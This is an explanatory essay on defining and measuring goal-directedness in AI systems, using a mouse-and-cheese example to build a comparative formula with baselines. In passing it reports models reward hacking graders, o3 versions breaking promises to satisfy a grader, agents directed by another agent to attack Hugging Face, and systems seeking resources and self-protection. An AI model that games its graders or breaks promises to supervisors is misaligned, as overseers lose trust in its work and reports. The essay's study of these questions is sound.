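# What it means for an AI system to have a goal over a period of time, and whether the answer depends on the observer

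## Systems, actions and the different things called goals

A goal attribution is a statement that a given system has a given goal, such as that a cat is trying to get out, that a firm is trying to ruin a competitor, or that a program was trying to win at chess. People often make such statements about AI systems, usually about their behaviour over some period. Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Nobody has settled what would make an answer to that question true. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all worked on the problem, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. A related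 notion, goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system's behaviour is pursuit of some goal.

These statements matter for arguments about AI risk, reports of test results and questions of responsibility. Many arguments that AI could be dangerous start from a system that competently pursues a goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, worry that such pursuit can go badly wrong in conditions the designers did not foresee, and that a system may gather resources and protect itself as a means to its goal. Evaluators use the same language for their findings. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes systems that "try to 'cheat'" by exploiting bugs in the code that scores them. Without the word "try", this would describe only a program whose output happened to trigger a bug. Questions of responsibility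 also depend on such language, because the law often infers intent from observable conduct. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, imagine a system that drafts contracts and inserts a clause harmful to one party. The developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires for fault, the user may have been too far from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties.

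### The mouse and the vocabulary

A small standard example from the literature illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse midway between two squares. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse perceives which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

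The *system* is whatever someone attributes the goal to: here the mouse, elsewhere a chess program, or a language model together with the software tools it can use. "Agent" is the more fashionable word, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no accepted definition of it. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Calling a system an agent would also partly prejudge whether it has goals, because Lassiter and Bent count goal-directed behaviour among the marks of an agent.

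The *environment* is everything outside the system that it can affect or that can affect it, such as the two squares and the cheese, or a chess program's board and opponent. An *observation* is what reaches the system from the environment, such as the smell of cheese from the left. Observations can be partial or misleading. An *action* is what the system does to the environment. For example, the mouse steps left, or a language model runs a command on a computer.

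A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives the system's next action from what it has observed. Policies for the mouse include "go towards the cheese", "toss a coin", "always go left", and the one MacDermott and colleagues use as their worked case, in which the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Unlike a record of what the system did, a policy covers situations that have not come up. If the cheese is to the left and the mouse steps left, that single observation is compatible with all four policies.

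An *outcome* is how things turn out, such as the mouse getting the cheese. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that fulfil the goal better. MacDermott and colleagues assign +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. When chance plays a part, policies are compared by their average, or expected, utility. The mouse that goes towards the cheese four times out of five has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that never misses scores 1, and the coin-tosser and the mouse that always goes left both score 0. The particular numbers are a convention. Kenton and colleagues score the same two outcomes 1 and 0, which ranks the policies in the same order. A utility function is a way to write down a goal precisely enough to calculate with it, and using one doesn't assume that the mouse has numbers in its head.

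An *intervention*, usually written do(...), sets one variable from outside and leaves the other causal mechanisms as they are. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but switching on a smoke machine does not. Kenton and colleagues use a version of the mouse example to show what interventions are for. The mouse must move without knowing where the cheese is, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction one time in four. Choosing right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left yields it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and leaves everything else alone, the two figures swap. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had the chance to learn about the change, should then start choosing left, whereas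 a mouse that only has a habit of going right will keep going right.

### Four things called the goal

An AI system's "goal" can mean at least four things, whereas "the mouse's goal" can hardly mean more than one, because nobody designed the mouse, trained it on a scoring rule or typed instructions to it.

A system's goal can mean what its designer intended. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose designer wants it to carry a mug from one place to another, reasonably quickly and without breaking anything. The goal can also mean the reward or loss used in training, which is a number that training raises or lowers by adjusting the system. For the mug robot, this might be a formula that favours keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. Such a formula approximates the designer's intention, sometimes poorly. Rudner and Toner describe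 how Amazon used the résumés of people it had previously hired to train a tool for rating job applicants. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but the tool favoured résumés resembling those of past recruits and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

The third candidate is the instruction in the prompt, the text a user gives the system. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, instructed a language model to walk to a marked square on a grid. An instruction is not quite the same as what the user wants. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists training objectives, deployment objectives, institutional objectives and users' actual intentions as things that may all differ.

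The last kind of goal is one that somebody attributes to the system to explain its behaviour. Rudner and Toner's "revealed specification" is close to this, but it means what the system does in use. An attributed goal is a hypothesis about that behaviour, and it also implies something about what the system would do next. European law already relies on this difference. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish the provider's intended purpose from the system's own objectives, which may be explicit, meaning the developer encodes them, or implicit, meaning an observer may deduce them from behaviour. The Commission describes objectives as internal to the system but lets people infer them from outside, without offering a procedure.

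*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the different things called a model's goal do not all match. A user asks a model for an odd number, but data attached to the request show that the automatic grader scoring the output rewards even ones. The model ignores the user's request and gives an even number. The instruction was to give an odd number, and the developers presumably intended the model to follow it. The reward was for an even number, and the goal that best explains the model's answer is to satisfy the grader.

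Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript by hand, so it shows only that such behaviour happens. They also ran a controlled test, because a model that aims to please the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version further, each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded completion,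 and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. These results support attributing the goal of pleasing the grader to the late version much better than a transcript does, at least in tasks like this one.

The goal that explains what a system does, the fourth sense, can differ from what training rewarded, the second, as an older experiment shows. In the video game *CoinRun*, a character runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained program generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was not badly written, since the designers wanted the coin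 and the reward was for the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses in retelling the case. There was also no prompt, so the goal that explains the running is not a goal in any of the other three senses.

Levine adds a case in which the goal did not come from a person. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got the goal of breaking into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, from another AI agent. Levine grants that with calculators and compilers, the goal belongs only to the human operator. That view is hard to maintain here, since no operator had this goal. From here on, "goal" alone means the fourth thing, the goal attributed to explain behaviour. The other three are often good evidence about it, but they are not what a person means by saying that the system was trying to do something.

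### Three questions about an attributed goal

People who disagree about a system's goal may disagree about which goal it has, how strongly it pursues that goal, or whether there is any fact of the matter.

The *CoinRun* program is a good example of the first kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes what the program learned as "move right", while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it as "go to the end of the level". When every level ends on the right, both goals produce the same behaviour, so an observer would need a level that ends on the left to tell them apart. A system's beliefs make the problem harder. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. An observer who didn't know about the map might conclude that the drone's goal was to leave the pizza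 on the highway. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing.

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish their work from that field by asking to what extent a system pursues a goal. A mouse that reaches the cheese four times in five seems less directed at cheese than one that never misses. But it might miss either because it is less motivated or because it has a poor sense of smell. Arghal and colleagues similarly argue that when an AI system consistently fails, it may lack ability rather than goal-directedness.

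The first two kinds of disagreement can also overlap. In one experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the marked square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of the moves that were not the best available took it nearer the key. Observers who agree on these numbers could describe the model as having one goal, pursued with some distraction, or two goals, one of them weak.

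Two people could see everything the model did on every grid, agree about all of it, and still disagree about whether it had the goal of collecting keys. One of them may be wrong, as one would be if they disagreed about the mouse's weight. Or the answer may depend partly on the observer, as whether a plant is a weed depends partly on the gardener. The usual starting point for this question is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. MacDermott and colleagues build their measure on it. The measure gives the 80% mouse an exact score for its pursuit of cheese, but only because someone first proposed cheese as the goal to test for and decided that a mouse moving at random should score zero.

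## The definition: doing more for an outcome than random actions would

The comparison with a mouse that moves at random leads to a general definition. A system has a goal over a period of time if its actions furthered the goal significantly more than other actions would have, and if the difference is due to the system. This is the comparative definition, and the other actions are its baseline. For example, a chess program had the goal of winning during a game if its moves made a win much more likely than random legal moves would have. If the program won only because its opponent never turned up, random moves would have won too, so the win is not evidence of a goal.

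The comparative definition is a general template rather than one author's proposal, and its parts appear in research on optimisation, in which a system pushes the world towards some outcomes rather than others. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a thing behaves like an agent when its presence makes events depart from their "default" course, and it is more agent-like the more specific the target it hits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that measures optimisation by the probability of doing at least as well as the system by default. If that probability is one in four, the system has shown two bits of optimisation, and each further halving adds a bit. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* suggests using a fixed reference agent as a "measuring stick", and considers agents that run for a set number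 of steps, which amounts to a period of time.

### The formula

Let t₀ and t₁ be the start and end of the interval, π the system's policy, and G a candidate goal. The system has goal G over the interval if

P(G | do(π)) − E[P(G | do(π′))] ≥ θ, with π′ ~ μ.

G is an outcome that either has or hasn't come about by t₁, such as the mouse getting the cheese. P(G | do(π)) is the probability of G when the system acts on policy π from t₀ to t₁ and every other causal mechanism stays as it is. In the second term, π′ is a policy that the system might have had instead, drawn at random from a probability distribution μ (written "π′ ~ μ"), and E is the average over such draws. The threshold θ is the smallest difference that counts.

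"Random actions" could mean that μ puts all its weight on one policy, which is to choose a direction by tossing a coin. It could also mean that μ puts equal weight on every deterministic policy. The mouse has four such policies: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, and always go right. They get the cheese with probability 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which averages 0.5, the same as for the coin toss.

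The do(...) keeps correlation alone from counting. Suppose a keeper brings cheese on cold days, and the mouse runs on its wheel on cold days to keep warm. Running then predicts cheese, but making the mouse run on a warm day would bring none, so the formula doesn't count running as a way of getting cheese. An intervention leaves fixed how the rest of the world works, but it can change what happens there. If we make a chess program play random moves, its opponent will reply with different moves but still choose them in the same way.

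The probability of any course of events is the product of three probabilities: that the cheese is on a particular side, that the mouse makes a particular move given where the cheese is, and that it gets the cheese given both. Changing the policy changes only the second. If the mouse goes towards the cheese four times in five, cheese on the left contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 and cheese on the right contributes the same, so P(G | do(π)) is 0.8. Choosing by coin flip gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is 0.3 lower.

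An outcome that is certain or impossible whatever the system does can never pass the test. If cheese lies on both sides, the mouse gets it whichever way it goes, so both terms are 1 and the difference is 0. If there is no cheese at all, both terms are 0 and the difference is again 0. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion". That definition has to state a similar restriction explicitly, whereas the subtraction here excludes such outcomes without a separate condition.

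The difference can also be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores −0.5, so it doesn't have the goal of getting cheese, though it does pass the test for avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same score, 0.69, to a mouse that always gets the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it, because it measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour, and both mice are perfectly predictable from how much they gain or lose. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could attach a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random.

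When a goal can be achieved to different degrees, expected utility can replace probability in both terms. The threshold then has to suit the utility scale. If cheese counts as +1 and no cheese as −1, the difference for the 80% mouse is 0.6 instead of 0.3, although nothing about the mouse has changed.

The definition averages over policies, whereas a close relative, "counterfactual optimization" in *The optimization toolbox*, averages over starting conditions. Counterfactual optimization ranks the possible states of the world from worse to better, measures how far a system climbs the ranking in a given span of time, and subtracts the average climb over a set of starting conditions. The subtraction removes the credit for systems that drift upwards by default, but it can also remove the credit for reliable success. If the set contains only different starting positions of one mouse, all of equal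 rank, and the mouse finds the cheese from every one of them, it never climbs further than its own average and scores zero. Averaging over policies avoids this by comparing the mouse with one that behaves differently, so reliable success counts in its favour.

### Ten choices

Suppose now that the mouse makes ten choices, and that a coin toss decides each time where the cheese is. The mouse misses the cheese, finds it, misses it again, and then finds it seven times in a row, for a total of 8 pieces. Random choices would get 5 on average, so the mouse got 3 more, or 0.3 more per choice. It had the goal of getting cheese over those ten choices if the threshold θ is 0.2, but not if θ is 0.4. Because random choices succeed half the time, even a mouse that found the cheese every time would beat them by only 0.5 per choice, so no mouse could meet a threshold of 0.6.

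The formula uses probabilities, so to apply it to this record, someone has to treat 8 out of 10 as an estimate of how likely the mouse's policy was to succeed. Several policies could have produced this record. The mouse may go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 every time, in which case the true difference is 0.3. It may have guessed three times, worked out what the smell meant, and made no mistakes after that. This is still a single policy, with learning as part of it, because a policy can depend on everything observed so far. Its expected score is 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 = 8.5, so the difference is 0.35. Or the mouse may have been choosing at random and got lucky, in which case the difference is 0.

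A system's policy is easier to estimate when researchers can repeat the situation. Arghal and colleagues estimated their language model's policy by running it many times on the same grid and counting how often it took each action. The mouse made only ten choices, so how much we can conclude from them is a question of statistical significance.

A definition can state clearly what would make a goal attribution true without giving anyone a way to find out whether it is. *Defining optimization* makes this distinction about optimising systems, which have no generally accepted formal definition. A formal definition would settle which systems optimise, but people would still need practical methods, probably using approximations, to identify them.

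### Goal, significance and causal attribution as primitive notions

The comparative definition uses three notions that it doesn't define: goal, significance and causal attribution. The goal specifies the outcome whose probabilities the formula compares. Significance, which θ stands in for, excludes trivial advantages, such as that of a mouse that reaches the cheese 501 times in 1,000. Causal attribution is the judgement that this system, and not something else, brought about the outcome. It excludes the wheel-running mouse and the chess program whose opponent never arrived, and the formula represents it with do(...) and the subtraction.

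A notion is primitive in a theory if the theory uses it without defining it. Every theory has some primitive notions, because definitions use other words, and a chain of definitions must either stop or become circular. In geometry, for example, we can leave "point" and "line" undefined and still prove theorems from statements about how they behave, such as that exactly one line passes through any two points.

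*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is an example of such a theory at an early stage. It leaves a policy's performance "totally unspecified", except that it is a real number that depends on the policy and on how long the policy has run. The paper adds one likely axiom, that a policy must have lower performance than another if it leads only to worse states. The author acknowledges that this isn't yet a conjecture, because most of the objects in it have a type but no definition. We can't prove or refute much about performance with so few constraints on it.

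A writer can also leave "goal" undefined and convey its meaning through examples. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses the word in a way that should include human well-being and exclude "pick actions that start with the letter A", though its author admits having no theoretical way to tell the two kinds apart. This approach works as long as new cases resemble the examples. It helps little with the *CoinRun* program, where people must decide whether "move right" is a goal or only a description of what the program does.

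A definition can legitimately take a notion as primitive, then, if people can apply that notion to the cases that matter without first answering the question the definition is for. "Goal" is the notion most likely to fail this test. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. That suits their purpose, which is to define control, but it would be circular in a definition of what it is for a mouse to have a goal, because whether the mouse desires the cheese is the question at issue. Leaving out "desired" removes the circularity. G is then just a set of possible outcomes, which anyone can specify without knowing what the mouse wants. However, this makes every set of outcomes a candidate, including absurd ones.

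Significance is less of a problem as a primitive, provided that whoever sets θ states its value and chooses it before seeing the score. For causal attribution, do(...) already has an exact meaning in the theory of causal models. MacDermott and colleagues use a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Given the arrows and the probabilities, anyone can calculate the effect of an intervention, and the product of three factors above is one such calculation. But the arrows are assumptions about the world, and they can be wrong.

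### The appeal of looking only at behaviour

A tester can apply the comparative definition without access to a system's internals. For a language model, the tester needs to know what the model does and what results, but not the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. The system doesn't have to be a computer. A mouse, a firm and a thermostat share no machinery, but they all act on an environment. The definition also suits a practical reason for asking about goals. Someone who fears that an AI agent will delete their files cares about what the agent brings about, and two agents that would act alike in every situation would delete the same files.

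Definitions closer to the ordinary idea of intention require more of a system. The one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) assumes that an AI system can be understood as using a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way. Roughly, the system has to work as if it knew what its actions lead to, and keep choosing well when conditions change. The paper says it is unclear how far this holds for language models. The comparative definition assumes nothing about what a system knows, so it can at least be applied to them.

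Applying the definition requires knowledge of the environment. The second term of the formula describes what would have happened if the system had acted at random, and no record of the system's actual behaviour contains that. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their measure, which can't be computed from observational data alone because it requires the ability to run various policies in the environment. That is easy with a chess program or a model walking on a grid. But if a firm ruined its competitor over the course of a year, nobody can rerun that year with the firm acting at random, so the second term has to come from a model of the market.

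A more serious worry is that the definition depends on results, and a system can try to bring about an outcome without succeeding. Levine describes connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. It now chills the room more reliably than random switching would, just as it kept the room warm when connected to the heater, so under the definition it has the opposite goal, although its own rule hasn't changed. This may be acceptable for a thermostat, but it is much less so for the drone that set a pizza down in traffic because of a faulty map, since the definition would give the drone the goal of leaving pizzas on highways. A defender could reply that one should look at more deliveries. If the map is right about most addresses, the drone brings pizzas to customers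 far more often than random flight would, and "deliver pizzas to customers" passes the test. That seems right, but it helps only if the map is mostly right. Under the definition, a drone that was wrong about every address would still be aiming at the wrong places.

The definition may also apply too widely. *Defining optimization* lists a bottle cap among its difficult cases. The cap keeps in water that could otherwise go anywhere, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to. Under the comparative definition, whether the cap has that goal depends on which alternatives μ covers. If μ covers only what the cap could do, the two terms are equal, because a cap can do only one thing, and it has no goal. If μ includes having no cap, keeping the water in may well pass the test.

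### Five choices

Before the definition gives a verdict about any system, someone has to choose:

1. The outcome. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 each time, the difference is 0.3 for getting the cheese on a single choice. For getting it at least six times in ten it is about 0.59 (0.97 against 0.38), and for getting it all ten times it is about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, the mouse has the first two goals and lacks the third.
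2. The interval. The ten choices are one option, but over the first three the mouse did worse than chance.
3. The alternatives, which μ describes. Tossing a coin is the simplest, and staying put is another.
4. The threshold θ. The record of ten choices passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.4.
5. The causal model, including the boundary of the system. Suppose that a lamp lights up on the side where the cheese is, and the mouse follows the lamp. If the lamp is part of the environment, it goes on pointing to the cheese while the alternative mice move at random, and the difference is the mouse's doing. If the system is the mouse and the lamp together, the alternatives include lamps that light up at random, and the goal belongs to the pair.

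None of the five choices is in the record of what the mouse did. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable, because one can view any system with outputs as if it had a goal. One could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. To determine whether a system *meaningfully* has a goal, people need commitments from outside the system, which the paper calls a reference frame. The five choices are one way to specify such a frame. Two people who make the same five choices and agree about the probabilities must also agree on whether the mouse had the goal of getting cheese.

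## What to compare the system with: random actions, inaction or the best it could do

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees on what the system did. Suppose again that the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. It would get the cheese half the time by tossing a coin and never by standing still. Suppose also that its nose points to the correct side only 85% of the time, so the best it could do is 85%. The mouse then does 30 percentage points better than random choice and 80 points better than inaction, and it achieves 86% of the possible improvement over random choice (30/35 ≈ 0.86).

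The table sets this mouse beside two others.

| Mouse | Chance of getting the cheese | Gain over random choice | Gain over standing still | Share of the attainable gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows a nose that is right 85% of the time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Has the same nose but tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Always follows a nose that is right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 100% |

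If the baseline is standing still and the threshold is 0.2, all three mice have the goal of getting cheese, even the coin-tosser, which ignores where the cheese is. Changing only the baseline, to random choice, leaves the top mouse as the only one with the goal. But the mouse with the poor nose does as well as a mouse with such a nose can, and it is the most goal-directed of the three by the measure in the last column.

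Comparing a system with inaction shows how much difference its actions made, but this is a poor test of goals because any activity has side effects. A mouse that runs about leaves more footprints than one that stands still, whatever its goal. Comparing the system with random actions cancels out most of these side effects, because a mouse that moves at random leaves about as many footprints as one looking for cheese.

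The random baseline has the opposite weakness when things go well by themselves. Suppose an AI agent controls a web server that would keep running if left alone. Random commands would sooner or later delete something important, so an agent that issues no commands does much better than random at keeping the server running, even if it issues none because it has crashed. Under the comparative definition with a random baseline, the crashed agent therefore has the goal of keeping the server running. With inaction as the baseline, it doesn't. An observer could require a system to beat both baselines, which would exclude the crashed agent and the coin-tossing mouse. But it would also exclude an agent that checks the server, sees that nothing needs doing, and rightly leaves it alone.

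It also isn't always clear what counts as inaction. For the driver of a moving car, it could mean holding the wheel still or letting go of it, and the car would end up in different places.

### What "random" means

Random choice seems better defined than inaction, but "random" can describe single actions or whole policies. This makes no difference for one choice between left and right, as we saw with the mouse's four deterministic policies, but it can make a large difference over several steps. Suppose a corridor has three squares, with the mouse on the left-hand square and the cheese on the right-hand one. If the mouse tosses a coin before every step, it reaches the cheese within twenty steps about 98% of the time. If we instead draw a policy at random, by fixing one direction for each square in advance, the mouse reaches the cheese only when the left-hand and middle squares both get "right",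 which is one time in four. Otherwise it pushes against the wall or walks back and forth until time runs out. A mouse that gets the cheese 60% of the time therefore does much worse than one taking random actions, but much better than one following a random policy.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use random policies in the second sense. They test whether a policy looks as if it serves some goal, without specifying which one. They build one pool of policies by drawing uniformly from all possible policies. For the other pool, they draw reward functions at random and find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on each. A policy's score is the probability of drawing it from this reward-seeking pool divided by the probability of drawing it from the uniform pool. To estimate the score, they train a classifier to tell which pool a policy came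 from. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability to the reward-seeking pool, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

In one experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states, four possible actions and therefore 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies. The best clue to whether a policy served a reward or was random was whether it contained actions that leave the system in the same state, as when a mouse pushes against a wall. Policies that serve a reward tend to avoid these actions, whereas random policies often get stuck repeating them.

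An easy clue like this also suggests a weak baseline. Xu and Rivera call uniformly random policies "a very poor baseline" for highly coherent ones, because the classifier may tell the two apart too easily. At 99.9% confidence the score is 999, and at 99.99% it is 9,999, so a tiny error in the classifier's confidence changes the score tenfold. They suggest a series of intermediate baselines, each a fair comparison for the next. Similarly, chess grandmasters play strong players, who have themselves beaten weaker ones, because beating an opponent who moves at random would show almost nothing about a grandmaster's strength.

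### Random text

The problem is at its worst with language models. A language model's most basic action is to choose the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If random behaviour means choosing every token at random, the baseline is gibberish, and any coherent text does better than it on many goals at once. Suppose a chatbot answers a request for a pancake recipe. Compared with a page of random tokens, the answer makes it more likely that the user will make pancakes. It also makes it more likely that the user will buy eggs, use up the butter, burn a finger and come back with another question. A higher threshold would rule out the burnt finger as a goal, but it can't separate making pancakes from buying eggs, because nearly everyone who follows the recipe needs eggs.

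One remedy is to make the random alternatives less absurd. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) does this in tests where language models stack toy blocks by typing commands. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The baseline is a tower of two blocks chosen at random, rather than the output of a model that types random tokens, which would almost never produce a valid command.

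The score depends heavily on which comparison we use. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, with all heights equally likely. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16 cm. Compared with a random pair, it has achieved half of the possible improvement. Compared with random typing, which leaves no tower, it has achieved 16/17, or 94%. The second figure mostly reflects the model's ability to type commands, and would fall only to 15/17, or 88%, if the model picked its blocks at random.

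Making actions coarser works when the task has obvious units, such as blocks or chess moves, but a recipe has none. For a recipe, an observer might take "random" to mean a random draw from what such systems usually do, and compare the chatbot's answer with those of other chatbots. The chatbot then no longer counts as having the goal of selling eggs, unless its recipe calls for unusually many of them. However, this baseline also rules out any goal that all the systems share. If every chatbot is built to keep its users talking, none does so more than usual, so none counts as having that goal. Similarly, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time shows no gain over the average in a population of equally good mice.

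It is often better to compare the system with itself in a situation that differs in one respect. Arghal and colleagues, whose language model was distracted by a useless key, also built grids with two equally short routes to the marked square, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, although a model indifferent to keys should take each route about half the time. It reached the marked square in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% in identical grids without a key. Højmark and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they had two copies of a model read opposite documents about what the grader rewards. For such comparisons, the experimenter needs a definite hypothesis about the goal, to know what to remove or reverse, and a system that can be run again.

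### When every policy does equally well

Sometimes random behaviour is also the best possible behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe three such cases, all variations on the mouse and the cheese. In "No Cheese", the mouse moves around a grid that contains no cheese. In "The Cheese-Craving Stone", a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In "The Black Hole Collector", a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In each case, every policy leads to the same result, so we can't tell from the results whether the mouse or the stone is pursuing anything. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the case without cheese that the behavioural definition is too permissive without qualification, because any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence.

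That conclusion holds for a definition that treats optimal behavior as enough for having a goal, but not for the comparative definition, which already excludes outcomes that are certain or impossible whatever the system does. A more general reply is that a system can't be directed at what it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure is zero in such cases.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they reply that when there is no cheese, zero is both the lowest and the highest score any behaviour can get. The score therefore shows only that the measure doesn't distinguish between behaviours, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They add that the proof may not cover the black hole, depending on what "affect" means. The mouse's choice does affect which way it goes, and one can model the two directions as leading to different states that happen to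 have the same utility.

The black hole example is a weak objection to the comparative definition because, as in the case with cheese on both sides, the difference is zero however one describes the states along the way.

The point about zero scores is stronger. If a mouse spent an hour sniffing every corner of an empty maze, most people would say it was looking for food, but under the comparative definition it had no such goal during that hour. The definition is therefore too strict in this case, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard expected it to be too permissive. MacDermott and colleagues similarly concede that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness on their own measure doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

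A defender of the definition can test the systems in a different environment. With cheese in the maze, a mouse that searches will find it more often than a mouse that wanders. If the black hole is avoidable, a mouse that collects black holes will still end up in it, and most others won't. The stone will do no better than before, wherever the cheese is. These tests separate the cases, but we can infer from them what the mouse was doing in the empty maze only if we assume it had the same policy there.

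Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that comparing a system with the best it could do might in theory handle the cases of the stone and the black hole. But neither has any attainable gain, so the share of that gain it achieved is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. That may be the right result, since a stone has no ability to fetch cheese and it makes little sense to ask how fully it uses one.

### Trying and succeeding

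Because the comparative definition depends on results, it can miss a goal that a system pursues without success, as with the pizza drone and its faulty map. Lack of skill has the same effect. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster loses every game, and so would a player who moved at random. The difference between them is zero, so under the definition the beginner didn't have the goal of winning, even though the beginner was trying to win.

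Changing the opponent helps somewhat. Suppose that against a club player, random moves never win and the beginner wins 10% of games. The beginner now does better than random, but a threshold of 0.2 still excludes a goal the beginner plainly has. If the beginner would win 12% of games with perfect concentration, then the beginner has achieved 10/12, or 83%, of the gain attainable at that level of skill. This seems a much better description of someone who is trying hard but isn't very good.

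Luck creates the reverse problem. A beginner may deliver checkmate without noticing it, and a record of that one game would suggest great success. The formula compares probabilities, so a rare accident adds little to the beginner's score over many games. But some accidents recur. Suppose a mouse likes to sleep beside a radiator, where someone always leaves the cheese. The mouse's probability of getting the cheese is 1, 0.5 higher than a coin-tosser's, and it achieves all of the attainable gain. None of these baselines would reveal that the mouse only wants to be warm, but moving the cheese away from the radiator would.

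A system can also try to reach a goal and still do worse than chance. Suppose a mouse's nose points to the wrong side 70% of the time and the mouse always follows it. It gets the cheese 30% of the time, 0.2 less often than a coin-tosser, so the definition counts it as avoiding cheese. A mouse with this nose would do best by running away from the smell, which would succeed 70% of the time, 0.2 more often than chance. Measured against that best performance, the mouse scores −0.2 / 0.2 = −1, the same as an animal that does everything it can to avoid cheese. To credit it with trying, an observer would have to judge its actions by where the mouse thinks the cheese is, which results alone don't reveal.

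### Comparing performance with ability

The share of attainable gain works best, then, for systems that are weak but not misled. Everitt and colleagues developed a version of it for language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R(actual) − R(random)) / (R(best) − R(random)).

R is a policy's average return, where return is the total reward the policy collects on a task. R(best) is the highest average return of any policy with the system's level of the relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means that the system made full use of those capabilities, and 0 means that it did no better than random. A negative score means that it did worse than random, and a score above 1 means that the estimate of its capabilities was wrong. Because the score is relative to the system's capabilities, a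 system can fail at much of a task and still be fully goal-directed.

It is hard to find out what a model could do if it used its abilities fully, so Everitt and colleagues broke tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In the two-block tower task, the model has to measure the heights of the blocks. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model can measure a block any number of times. Averaging four measurements of a 9 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.9 cm to 0.45 cm. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is R(best).

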